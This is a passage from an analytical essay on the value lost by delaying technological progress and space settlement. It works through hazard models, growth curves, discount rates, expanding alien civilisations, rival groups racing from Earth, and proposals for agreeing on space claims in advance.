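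The result depends on the hazard eventually falling towards zero. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Catastrophe is also certain under a permanent standstill, because the hazard stays constant for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the hazard may fall because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. In their model, the hazard rises at first and then declines as technology advances.

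Faster progress can still be fatal if safety measures improve at a rate that doesn't depend on technological progress. In one of their examples, technology grows as (1 + t)^k, and safety measures multiply the hazard by 1/(1 + t)². Total risk is finite when k is below 1, but speeding up technology so that k exceeds 1 makes it infinite and removes any chance of long-term survival. Slowing technology while safety measures catch up would have the opposite effect.

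The analysis also covers transition risk, which here comes from making new discoveries. At a given level of technology, the hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time spent at each level, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 0, only the level of technology affects the hazard, and doubling the speed halves the total risk. If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect the total, as when each discovery carries a set risk whenever it happens. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total.

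When all the risk comes from new discoveries, a complete pause is safe while it lasts, but it doesn't change the total risk because the same risks remain when it ends. Proceeding more slowly does reduce the total if ζ is above 1. A good policy response raises this threshold, because faster progress also leads people to spend more on safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's numerical example, the threshold rises from 1 to 5 once safety spending has begun, though they warn that their formula exaggerates how cheaply one safety measure can cover many experiments at once.

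Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) later revised the paper and concluded that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is usually above zero and may be high. In a passage from the revised version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they add that this rate can be finite if faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous. Some slowing could then be safer, but a complete stop would not be, as long as existing technology carries any risk.

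### A bet on the fixed end

Another reply, the online essay *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, accepts Ord's distinction and argues that people should act as if the end were fixed. It argues that a civilisation that destroys itself was probably fragile, badly governed and confined to a small region, and that it probably ended early. Civilisations that last until some outside event stops them should contain far more value. If the two kinds are equally likely, the essay recommends choosing what is best for the more valuable kind, which is faster progress.

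Only part of this argument fits Ord's formula. Wider settlement makes an advancement more valuable because it raises v_τ, the value of the final years, but a longer future doesn't, because its length cancels out.

The essay notes that its conclusion would reverse if self-inflicted ends were, say, 15 times as likely as fixed ones and the futures with fixed ends only 10 times as valuable. Ord's rule gives the same result if those futures are 10 times as valuable per year as the present. The chance of a fixed end is then 1 in 16, so pv_τ is about 0.6 times v₀, which is too low to favour speed. But if the final years are a million times as valuable as the present because the civilisation has spread so widely, the same odds favour speed overwhelmingly. The essay also notes that faster progress could make a self-inflicted end more likely, which no fixed value of p can represent.

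Ord suggests advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. According to the essay, people probably can't reliably separate safe research from dangerous research, since early nuclear physicists could not have foreseen how much their work would change the risks civilisation faces. Intergalactic departures are easier to single out than a line of research, so a civilisation could postpone them without slowing its work on safety.

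## When value per year grows, peaks or levels off

The losses calculated for a fixed end date are based on a civilisation producing the same value every year once it has expanded. If value per year keeps rising, the final years are the most valuable, so a delay that pushes them past the end date loses a larger share of the total value than of the time. The size of this extra loss depends on how fast value is still growing at the end date.

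### The loss for each shape of curve

Suppose the end comes T years from now whatever anyone does, and the years spent waiting are worth almost nothing. A one-year delay shifts the curve of value per year, v(t), one year later, so the curve's final year is lost. The share lost is about v(T)/V, the value of that final year divided by the total.

If value per year grows as a power of time, v(t) = ktⁿ, the total is kTⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), and the share lost is

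(n + 1)/T.

If value per year is constant, n = 0 and the loss is 1/T. The loss is 3/T if value per year grows with the square of time, and 4/T if it grows with the cube.

If value grows exponentially at a rate g, so that v(t) = v₀e^(gt), the total over T years is v₀(e^(gT) − 1)/g. Once growth has continued for a few centuries at ordinary rates, the final year's share of this total is almost exactly g, so it barely depends on how long the future lasts. The table compares these shapes for a future of a billion years.

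| Value per year | Share lost per year of delay | One year | One century | One million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1/T | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% |
| Grows as t² | 3/T | 1 in 330 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 0.3% |
| Grows as t³ | 4/T | 1 in 250 million | 1 in 2.5 million | 0.4% |
| Grows 2% a year | g | 2% | 86% | Practically everything |

The case in the last row would overturn the argument. A year's delay would lose about 110 million times as much value as the loss of galaxies at the edge accounts for. To justify a century's delay, safety work would have to multiply the chance of success by more than seven, which is impossible if that chance already exceeds 14%. The loss is so large because a civilisation growing at 2% a year produces half of all its value in its last 35 years, even if it has existed for a billion years. Ord points out that moving an exponential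 curve earlier has the same effect as making every future moment better by a fixed proportion.

But the growth has to continue right up to the end. Suppose value grows at rate g and then stays level for P years. The total is about v(T) × (P + 1/g), so a year's delay loses

1/(P + 1/g).

At 2% growth, the growth phase is worth as much as 50 more years on the plateau. If the plateau lasts 10,000 years, the share of total value lost to a one-year delay falls from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10,050.

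### Why settlement gives a cube or a square

A civilisation that spreads in all directions at a constant speed s occupies a volume of (4/3)πs³t³ after t years. If each place it settles supplies a lasting stream of value, such as starlight or a home for people, value per year is proportional to the whole volume and grows as t³. If each place instead holds a fixed stock of materials or energy that settlers soon use up, only the newest layer of settlements produces value. That layer's size is proportional to the sphere's surface area, so value per year grows as t². Ord draws this distinction in a footnote.

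Stars that burn for trillions of years act as streams in any shorter future, unless settlers take them apart. Taking them apart makes little difference to the loss from delay, changing it only from 4/T to 3/T.

The expansion of space eventually stops both kinds of growth. With lasting streams, value per year levels off as ships approach the limit of the reachable universe, and the loss from a year's delay settles at the usual 1 in 5.5 billion. If the future lasts only a billion years, the expansion of space has little effect, and the loss is about 1 in 240 million, compared with 1 in 250 million without it. With fixed stocks, the number of new galaxies that ships reach each year rises at first, peaks about 19 billion years from now according to Ord's equations, and then falls towards zero.

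### Tarsney's cubic growth model

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2019), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses cubic growth to test longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. He compares spending $1 million on reducing existential risk with giving the same money to people in extreme poverty. The expected value of the first option is

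p ∫ (vₑ + vₛ n(st)) e^(−rt) dt,

where t = 0 is a thousand years from now, when settlement begins, and the integral runs until the last stars burn out in 10¹⁴ years. He chooses mostly cautious values:

- p, the increase in the chance of surviving the next thousand years, is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He assumes that humanity's entire effort over that time could raise the chance by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys two trillionths of the effort.
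- vₑ, the value produced on Earth each year, is 6 billion healthy years of life.
- vₛ, the value produced around each settled star, is 300 million healthy years of life a year.
- s, the speed of settlement, is 10% of the speed of light.
- n(st) is the number of stars within the distance settled so far. He uses 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ stars per cubic light year out to 130,000 light years, and 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ beyond that. (His own count of stars in the Virgo Supercluster implies a tenth of this second density.)
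- r is the yearly rate of events that erase whatever difference the money made. A later catastrophe would do this, and so would the rise of another civilisation that could have taken our place.

Tarsney leaves r open because it is the hardest parameter to estimate and the one that matters most. He finds that reducing risk is the better use of the money if r is below about 0.000182 a year. When cubic growth dominates, the integral is proportional to 1/r⁴, so dividing r by ten multiplies the expected value by 10,000. In his alternative model, where humanity never leaves the Solar System and value stays constant, r has to be below 0.00000004 a year for reducing risk to be the better use.

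He also tries starting settlement 500 years later, which lowers the threshold only from 0.000182 to 0.000178. In the published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, which uses a more effective health programme for comparison, the threshold falls from 0.000135 to 0.000133. The delay reduces expected value by more than these small changes suggest. If settlement starts d years later and r stays the same, the expected value of settlement is multiplied by e^(−rd). With r at 0.000182, a 500-year delay removes about 9% of it. The threshold falls by only 2% because a slightly lower r is enough to make up the loss.

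Under a steady hazard, each year of delay reduces the future's expected value by a fraction r, just as it does when value per year is constant. At Tarsney's threshold, r is about 1 in 5,500. Tarsney keeps r constant partly to make the test hard for longtermism, and notes that many people expect it to fall as a civilisation spreads out. His model also ignores the expansion of space, which becomes important only after billions of years, too late to affect his comparison.

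### Whether exponential growth could last

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, calculate that growth of 2% a year, a seemingly modest rate that economies have managed in recent times, would multiply the world economy by 10⁸⁶⁰ over 100,000 years. In that time, even light-speed ships could settle little beyond the Milky Way.

They then try increasingly absurd ways of reaching such a figure. If people could turn all the matter in and around the galaxy into 4 × 10⁴⁰ human beings, each producing $1 million a year, the average return over 100,000 years on everything humanity could invest today would be 0.08% a year. If each of those people produced 10¹⁰⁰ dollars a year, the return would still be only 0.3%. In the longer run, because of the speed of light, the matter within reach can grow no faster than the cube of time, so they conclude that economic growth can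 be no faster than polynomial.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar calculation, quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*. If the economy kept doubling every 15 years, it would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years, but the galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. At 2% a year, the economy would grow by a factor of 10⁷⁰ in about 8,100 years.

Counting atoms may not be the right way to set the limit. According to a comment on the online essay *This can't go on*, Ord suggested in 2009 that consciousness might have economies of scale. One enormous digital mind might then be worth more than many small ones built from the same matter. Value per year could then grow faster than t³, but not exponentially unless the economies of scale were extraordinary. If it rose with the square of the resources, for example, it would grow as t⁶, and a year's delay would lose 7/T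 of the total.

Sandberg and Manheim acknowledge that value in a broader sense could have a far higher limit than economic output. They calculate that the space occupied by the Milky Way could in theory store 10¹³⁴ bits, enough to write down a number with about 3 × 10¹³³ digits. If value were the largest number a civilisation could store, it could grow exponentially for a very long time. They doubt that anyone thinks of value this way.

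Exponential growth in wealth also doesn't imply exponential growth in wellbeing. Tarsney notes that economists usually assume each extra unit of consumption adds less to wellbeing than the one before. If wellbeing rose with the logarithm of income, steady percentage growth in income would make wellbeing grow linearly, and a year's delay would lose 2/T of the total value.

If the future lasted only a few thousand years, value per year could still grow at 2% until the end. Delaying all progress by a year would then lose about 2% of the future's total value, which is a serious objection to slowing progress. But no ship could reach another large galaxy in that time, so postponing intergalactic expansion would lose nothing.

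### Peaks and plateaus

Value per year might also rise to a peak and then decline. If a delay shifts the whole curve later, little is lost, because the years cut off at the end have low value. A delay loses more value if the civilisation still hasn't caught up when it should be at its peak.

Ord finds that a lead is worth most when it lasts exactly until the peak and then disappears. A one-year delay that lasts until the peak loses one year of value at the peak level. If the future's total value equals W such years, the share lost is 1/W.

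If value per year rises and falls in straight lines over T years, W is T/2. If it rises by 2% a year and then falls at the same rate, W is only 100 years, so a year's delay loses 1% however long the future lasts. Ord says that bringing progress forward could rival reducing existential risk if it led up to a very high and narrow peak.

The supply of starlight has no narrow peak, since a galaxy has fuel for about 150 billion years at its present brightness. A civilisation could create a narrow peak by using its stored energy quickly, but it would choose the date. If it started late, it could have its peak later, and would miss it only if something else ended the future first.

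Value per year seems more likely to level off than to peak if technology has limits and the stars shine steadily. In *How useful is “Progress”?*, Christiano (2013) argues that faster progress changes how soon we reach our eventual state, but not what that state is. On this view, hurrying does little for people in the distant future, because value per year will have reached the same plateau either way.

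Ord's formula shows that the height of the plateau still matters. If the end date is fixed, a civilisation that reaches the plateau a year late spends one year less there. If it has spread to billions of worlds, that year could be worth far more than all of history so far.

If value levels off at a plateau that lasts a billion years and produces a billion times as much per year as we do now, a year's delay loses as much value as the present world would produce in a billion years. That is still only a billionth of the total. Christiano's argument is therefore a good reason to put safety first, but it does little to show that a delay with no benefit would be harmless.

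### Diminishing returns to more galaxies

So far, we have assumed that reaching twice as many galaxies is twice as good. If each extra galaxy adds less value than the one before, the outer shell's share of the total value is smaller than its share of the reachable galaxies.

If value per year is proportional to Nᵅ, where N is the number of galaxies a civilisation holds, a small proportional loss of galaxies causes α times as large a proportional loss of value. With α at 0.5, the yearly edge loss falls from 1 in 5.5 billion to 1 in 11 billion. If value rises only with the logarithm of N, the loss falls to about 1 in 130 billion. If one settled galaxy is as good as a billion, the shell of galaxies lost at the edge would have added no value. A year's delay then loses at most a year's use of one galaxy, which is about one part in 10 trillion of the total if the galaxy's stars supply value at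 a constant rate for 10 trillion years.

Diminishing returns to the total number of people who ever live don't fit Ord's method of adding up value over time, but they have a similar effect on how much value is lost through delay. If each additional life adds less value than the one before, losing a given percentage of future lives loses a smaller percentage of the value.

On either view, an existential catastrophe loses nearly everything, so diminishing returns strengthen the case for giving up some galaxies in exchange for safety. Increasing returns would weaken that case only slightly. If value rose with the square of the number of galaxies, the share of value lost per year of delay would double to about 1 in 2.8 billion.

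### Giving later wellbeing less weight

Under pure time preference, which discounts wellbeing merely because it comes later, each year of delay reduces value by about the discount rate, whatever the cosmology. A century's delay loses 63% of the value at a rate of 1% a year, and 10% at 0.1%. For the loss from time preference to be as small as the yearly loss at the edge of the reachable universe, the rate could be no more than 1.8 in 10 billion a year.

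Pure time preference gives people a reason to hurry towards better medicine, but a civilisation that discounts at such rates has almost no reason to care about other galaxies. Andromeda, the nearest large one, is more than two million years away at light speed. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, anything that happens there has less than 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ of the weight it would have today. Postponing intergalactic ships would lose a large share of their value, but that value is already practically zero.

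In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible". Ord also rejects it, citing experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when a benefit came if it went to somebody else. He also objects that discounting would turn the case for faster progress into a case for impatience, where people get good things sooner even if that means fewer good things overall.

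Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, defend a form of it. They don't think later wellbeing is less valuable in itself. They argue that people have good reasons to care less about it because of their own place in time:

- Later generations will probably be better off, so it is fair to expect them to bear more of the cost of helping those who are not.
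- People have special duties to those close to them, and these ties weaken over time. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen suggests that the present generation may care more about the next one because its members are our children.
- Only people alive now can help others alive now, whereas future people can receive help both from us and from their own contemporaries. Beard and Kaczmarek compare this to two collapsed mineshafts joined by a one-way tunnel. Rescuers in the first shaft can reach both groups of trapped miners, but those in the second can't come back to help the first group.
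- Without time preference, the present generation might have to sacrifice almost everything. The economist Kenneth Arrow imagined an investment open only to the first generation that would bring a small benefit to every generation after it. If the generations never ended, any sacrifice would be worth making, which he considered an unacceptable burden.

The philosopher Derek Parfit objected to the argument from growth. He argued that some future people will be badly off, and that it is wrong to discount their wellbeing on the grounds that their contemporaries are rich. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that those rich contemporaries will be better able to help them than we are.

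Even if these reasons are sound, they don't support a constant discount rate over billions of years. At a constant rate, a one-year delay reduces something's weight by the same fraction whether it is due now or in a billion years. Family ties can't explain that, because people alive a billion years from now and people alive a year later would be equally remote descendants. If a year's weight were instead inversely proportional to its distance from us, delaying something a billion years away by one year would reduce its weight by only one part in a billion.

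Investment returns don't support a constant discount rate either. People often discount future money because they could invest money now and have more later. Sandberg and Manheim argue that, on this reasoning, limits on growth favour very low discount rates over long periods. A quantity that grows with the cube of time has a growth rate of only 3/t a year after t years, which is three parts in a million after a million years. A steady risk of extinction could justify a constant rate, but not in a calculation that already includes the risk, because that would count it twice.

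Arrow's argument about how much one generation may have to give up for others counts against rushing settlement. On Bostrom's figures, people today might have to make almost any sacrifice to bring settlement forward slightly. Beard and Kaczmarek think a time preference greatly weakens duties of this kind, but they expect it to weaken the duty to prevent extinction much less. Extinction this century would also prevent the lives of the next few generations, whose wellbeing keeps much of its weight even when discounted at 1% a year.

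## When others are also expanding

The calculations so far assume that galaxies stay empty until our ships arrive. If others are expanding too, a delay can let them permanently take territory we would have reached first. A civilisation in another part of the universe would gain only a thin layer of territory for each year we waited, but a rival group on Earth might take nearly everything.

### A border between two civilisations

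Suppose another civilisation is spreading towards us at light speed, and its front is now 2 billion light years away in comoving distance. If our ships left today at the same speed, the two fronts would meet halfway, 1 billion light years from here. If our ships left a year later, the other front would be one light year closer by then, so the meeting point would be half a light year nearer to us.

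If neighbours like this surrounded us at a border R light years away, each year of delay would remove a layer half a light year thick. The share of our territory lost would be

3 × 0.5/R = 3/(2R).

With R at 1 billion light years, each year of delay loses 1.5 billionths of the territory, about eight times the fraction lost yearly at the edge of the reachable universe, but the absolute loss is much smaller. At Ord's density of galaxies, the territory would contain about 3.8 million galaxies, and every 180 years of delay would lose one, compared with three a year at the edge of the reachable universe.

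| Distance to the border (light years) | Share lost to a 1-year delay | To a century | To a million years | Compared with the edge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230 million | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 1.5 million | 0.65% | 36 times as large |
| 1 billion | 1 in 670 million | 1 in 6.7 million | 0.15% | 8 times as large |
| 1.5 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 5.5 times as large |
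| 8.25 billion | 1 in 5.5 billion | 1 in 55 million | 0.018% | Equal |

The formula slightly understates the loss, because the border moves by exactly half a light year only on the straight line between the two starting points. Elsewhere the fronts meet at an angle and the border moves further. For a cube-shaped territory whose faces are 1 billion light years away at their nearest points, a year's delay would lose about 1.9 billionths of the territory.

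Ship speed also matters here, although it cancels out of the yearly edge loss. If both civilisations travelled at half the speed of light, their fronts would still meet in the middle, but a year's delay would move the border by only a quarter of a light year, so the share lost would be half as large as at light speed.

Very long delays are far more dangerous with neighbours than without them. If the other front is 2 billion light years away, it will reach Earth in a little over 2 billion years, and a civilisation still waiting then would lose everything. With no neighbours, a civilisation that waited that long would lose about 30% of the reachable galaxies.

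### How near the borders might be

Nobody has detected an expanding civilisation, so estimates of their spacing come from models. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, model civilisations they call "grabby". These all expand at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control and stop only when they meet each other. The model has three parameters:

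- **Speed.** Slowly expanding civilisations would fill large, noticeable patches of our sky, and we see none. If they expand at more than about three quarters of light speed, their fronts follow so closely behind their light that most places from which anyone could see them have already been taken. Hanson and colleagues therefore conclude that any grabby civilisations expand very fast.
- **How often they arise.** Humanity might become grabby within the next ten million years or so, so Hanson and colleagues treat today's date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilisations begin.
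- **How the chance grows with time.** If life has to pass through n very unlikely steps to reach our level, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. From the timing of events in Earth's history, they take 6 as a middle estimate of n.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. At the galaxy density the paper uses, these territories would be spheres with radii of about 230 million to 1.5 billion light years. The top and third rows of the table show the loss from delay for borders at those distances. In the paper's model, halving the speed of expansion also halves the average distance between civilisations, so the relative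 loss from delay does not depend on speed.

The main argument for the model is that it explains why humanity has appeared so early. If many unlikely steps are needed and planets around small stars can support life for trillions of years, more than 99% of advanced life should arise after today. Grabby civilisations would set a deadline, because no one like us could arise in a region they had already filled.

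Without the unlikely steps, humanity's early appearance may need little explanation. Olson's *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) uses three models of when intelligent life appears if nobody expands. Their average dates fall between 14.9 and 17.1 billion years after the Big Bang, with a standard deviation of about 5 billion years. By these models, humanity is only slightly early at 13.75 billion years. Hanson and colleagues reply that almost all earlier calculations left out the effect of the unlikely steps. But Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that Mills and colleagues forcefully challenged the idea of such steps in 2025.

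Kipping's model instead assumes that expansions begin at a constant rate per galaxy, starting 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. At close to light speed, half the universe would be full by now if about one galaxy in a billion had started an expansion. At a tenth of light speed, it would take about one in a million. If space were divided equally among these starting points, each would get a sphere with a radius of about 9 billion light years in the fast case and 0.9 billion in the slow one. A civilisation starting today would get less than an equal share, since older ones would already hold half of space. Borders are closer in Hanson and colleagues' model than in Kipping's fast case, mainly because their power law makes most expansions recent. Recent expansions have had less time to grow, so it takes more of them to fill the same space.

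We can't work out which estimate is right from the fact that we see no other civilisations. Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, finds that we might see none beyond the Milky Way even if a substantial part of the universe were already full.

Other critics doubt that expansion would be so steady. Kipping describes proposals that settlers would spread slowly and unevenly, that population control would hold them back, or that they would leave large regions empty. A common reply is that explanations based on choice need every civilisation to make the same choice, because a single exception could fill a vast region. There may also be no other expanding civilisations, in which case the yearly loss at the edge stays the same.

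Even at the nearest of these borders, a million-year delay would lose less than 1% of the territory. Distant neighbours therefore raise the gain in safety needed to justify a delay, but most safety gains would still be large enough.

### Rivals who start from Earth

Two groups leaving from Earth start in the same place, so there is no midpoint between them where they would meet. If one leaves a year before the other at the same speed, it arrives first everywhere. If the first to arrive keeps each galaxy permanently, the group that waited gets nothing. If both had waited, each would have lost only 1.8 in 10 billion of its share, so waiting alone makes a group's loss 5.5 billion times as large.

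*Persistent Path-Dependence*, from the research organisation Forethought, explains how a "finders keepers" rule could have such lasting effects. If defending a star system is much easier than attacking it, the first owners can hold it indefinitely. Launching first could also take little energy. Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output could send small craft to every star system in the Milky Way and to every galaxy beyond it.

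But a head start matters less for distant targets, because a slightly faster ship has time to overtake. Suppose the first ship travels at half the speed of light. To arrive first, a ship leaving a year later would have to be about 13% faster if the target were Alpha Centauri, but only 1 part in 5 million faster if it were Andromeda.

Chance could also decide who arrives first. In the online discussion where Christiano estimated the losses from delay, another participant suggested that arrival times might vary by thousands of years, so launching a few decades late would lose little territory on average. If each group's arrival time had a standard deviation of 1,000 years, a group that left 30 years late would still arrive first about 49% of the time. The late group would arrive first less often if the leading group sent many ships to each target, since only one of those ships would need to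 get there first.

Arriving first may not be enough to hold a system, either. Jordan Stone's essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that newcomers might need about 20 years to build the first large array of solar collectors around a star and would be vulnerable until then. The expansion of space stretches a one-year lead to five years by the time ships reach the median galaxy, so a group would need to leave about four years before its rival to arrive 20 years ahead.

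Stone expects groups to settle most of this contest before any ships leave for other stars. A group that used its first solar collectors to build more could grow so fast that a rival starting four years later would need about 80 times the original investment to catch up. These figures come from a model Stone has not published, but they show how a delay too short to matter to humanity as a whole could be decisive for one group.

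Christiano makes the same distinction. He estimates that delay loses a billionth of total value a year, and he calls this loss the social cost of delay. He thinks the main reason to move quickly early on is to claim nearby stars under a first-come rule, but he expects people to abandon that rule before they settle space. He also expects early agreements to keep people who want years or decades to deliberate from falling far behind those who move faster.

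### What the rival does with the territory

What the waiting group loses, somebody else gains. To find the total loss, let w be the value a rival would create in a galaxy, as a share of what we would have created there. At a border with a distant civilisation, the total loss from a year's delay is

(1 − w) × 3/(2R),

measured as a share of what our territory would have been worth. With R at 1 billion light years and w at 0.9, this comes to 1.5 in 10 billion, slightly less than the yearly edge loss. If w is 1, the border loss disappears from the total, because the rival reaches the lost galaxies almost exactly when we would have. All that remains is the cost of arriving a year late inside our own border, about 1 part in 10 trillion if the galaxies stay equally useful for 10 trillion years.

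For two groups on Earth that would otherwise have divided the galaxies equally, the total falls from (1 + w)/2 to w when one waits and the other takes everything. The share lost is

(1 − w)/(1 + w).

This is zero if w is 1, 5% if w is 0.9, a third if w is 0.5, and 100% if w is 0. If w is negative because the rival would fill its galaxies with suffering, the outcome is worse than if nobody had expanded. If the rival would do better than the group that waited, the total rises. The same question arises about AI successors that replaced humanity.

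Each group may also think poorly of the other's plans. Both could then fear losing a lot of value if the other expanded first, even if an impartial observer would see almost no loss.

Racing to expand can waste resources that then go to no one. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes competitors who use up resources to settle the universe as fast as possible, though all of them would prefer to go slower. If the race used up 1% of the reachable resources, as much would be lost as if everyone had waited about 55 million years.

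Carlsmith thinks better coordination could prevent this waste, except with what he calls locusts, which care only about growing and consuming resources as quickly as they can. They would have no reason to accept a slower race. Since w would be close to zero for them, the total loss from letting them go first would be almost as large as the private loss. The size of the advantage they would gain from being wasteful depends on the physics of space settlement, which Carlsmith leaves open.

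### Agreeing on claims before anyone leaves

If rivals can make a binding agreement, a group can wait without losing its share. A thousand years of negotiation would be worthwhile if it preserved just 1.8 in 10 million of the resources that a race would otherwise waste.

Existing law is only a weak starting point. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that the Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming celestial bodies as national territory. Under the Artemis Accords, a newer set of principles led by the United States, extracting resources doesn't by itself count as such a claim, but China and Russia have declined to join.

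Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests adding a clause to new space laws that would make claims outside the Solar System conditional on international agreement. Other restrictions could take effect only when needed, such as when the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's. It also recommends temporary agreements, citing the satellite organisation Intelsat, whose members worked under interim rules for nine years before definitive ones came into force.

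80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that a serious delay may require more international agreement than is feasible, because companies and governments both have strong reasons to press ahead. It says a promising alternative is to decide in advance how to allocate property and resolve disputes. If its claims were secure, a group could wait without giving up its share, though it would still lose the most distant galaxies it could otherwise have reached.

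Enforcement would have to be arranged before launch. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) notes that settlers in nearby galaxies might need millions of years to learn of a violation and respond. It proposes that every probe leaving the Solar System carry a superintelligent AI system to enforce property rights and limits on racing wherever the probe settled. Forethought accepts that designing the rules might delay the first launches. A mistake in the rules could last as long as the settlements, and Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the system would enforce only those narrow rules.

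Another proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). According to the online critique *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, the plan would hand out a tenth of all space resources immediately, another tenth after a century, a third after a thousand years, and so on at longer and longer intervals. To leave more decisions open for later, the critique proposes allocating everything within 1,000 light years first, then assigning successive layers farther out through future competitions or civic processes.

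The order of allocation matters if nobody may send ships to a galaxy before it has an owner. If the intervals in the first plan kept growing tenfold, the last tenth would become available after 10 billion years, when 83% of today's reachable galaxies would be out of range. If each tenth were chosen at random, the plan would lose about 10% of the galaxies. Starting with the nearest galaxies would increase the loss, because the farthest ones are the first to become unreachable. Allocating the farthest tenth first and working inward would avoid almost all of the loss.
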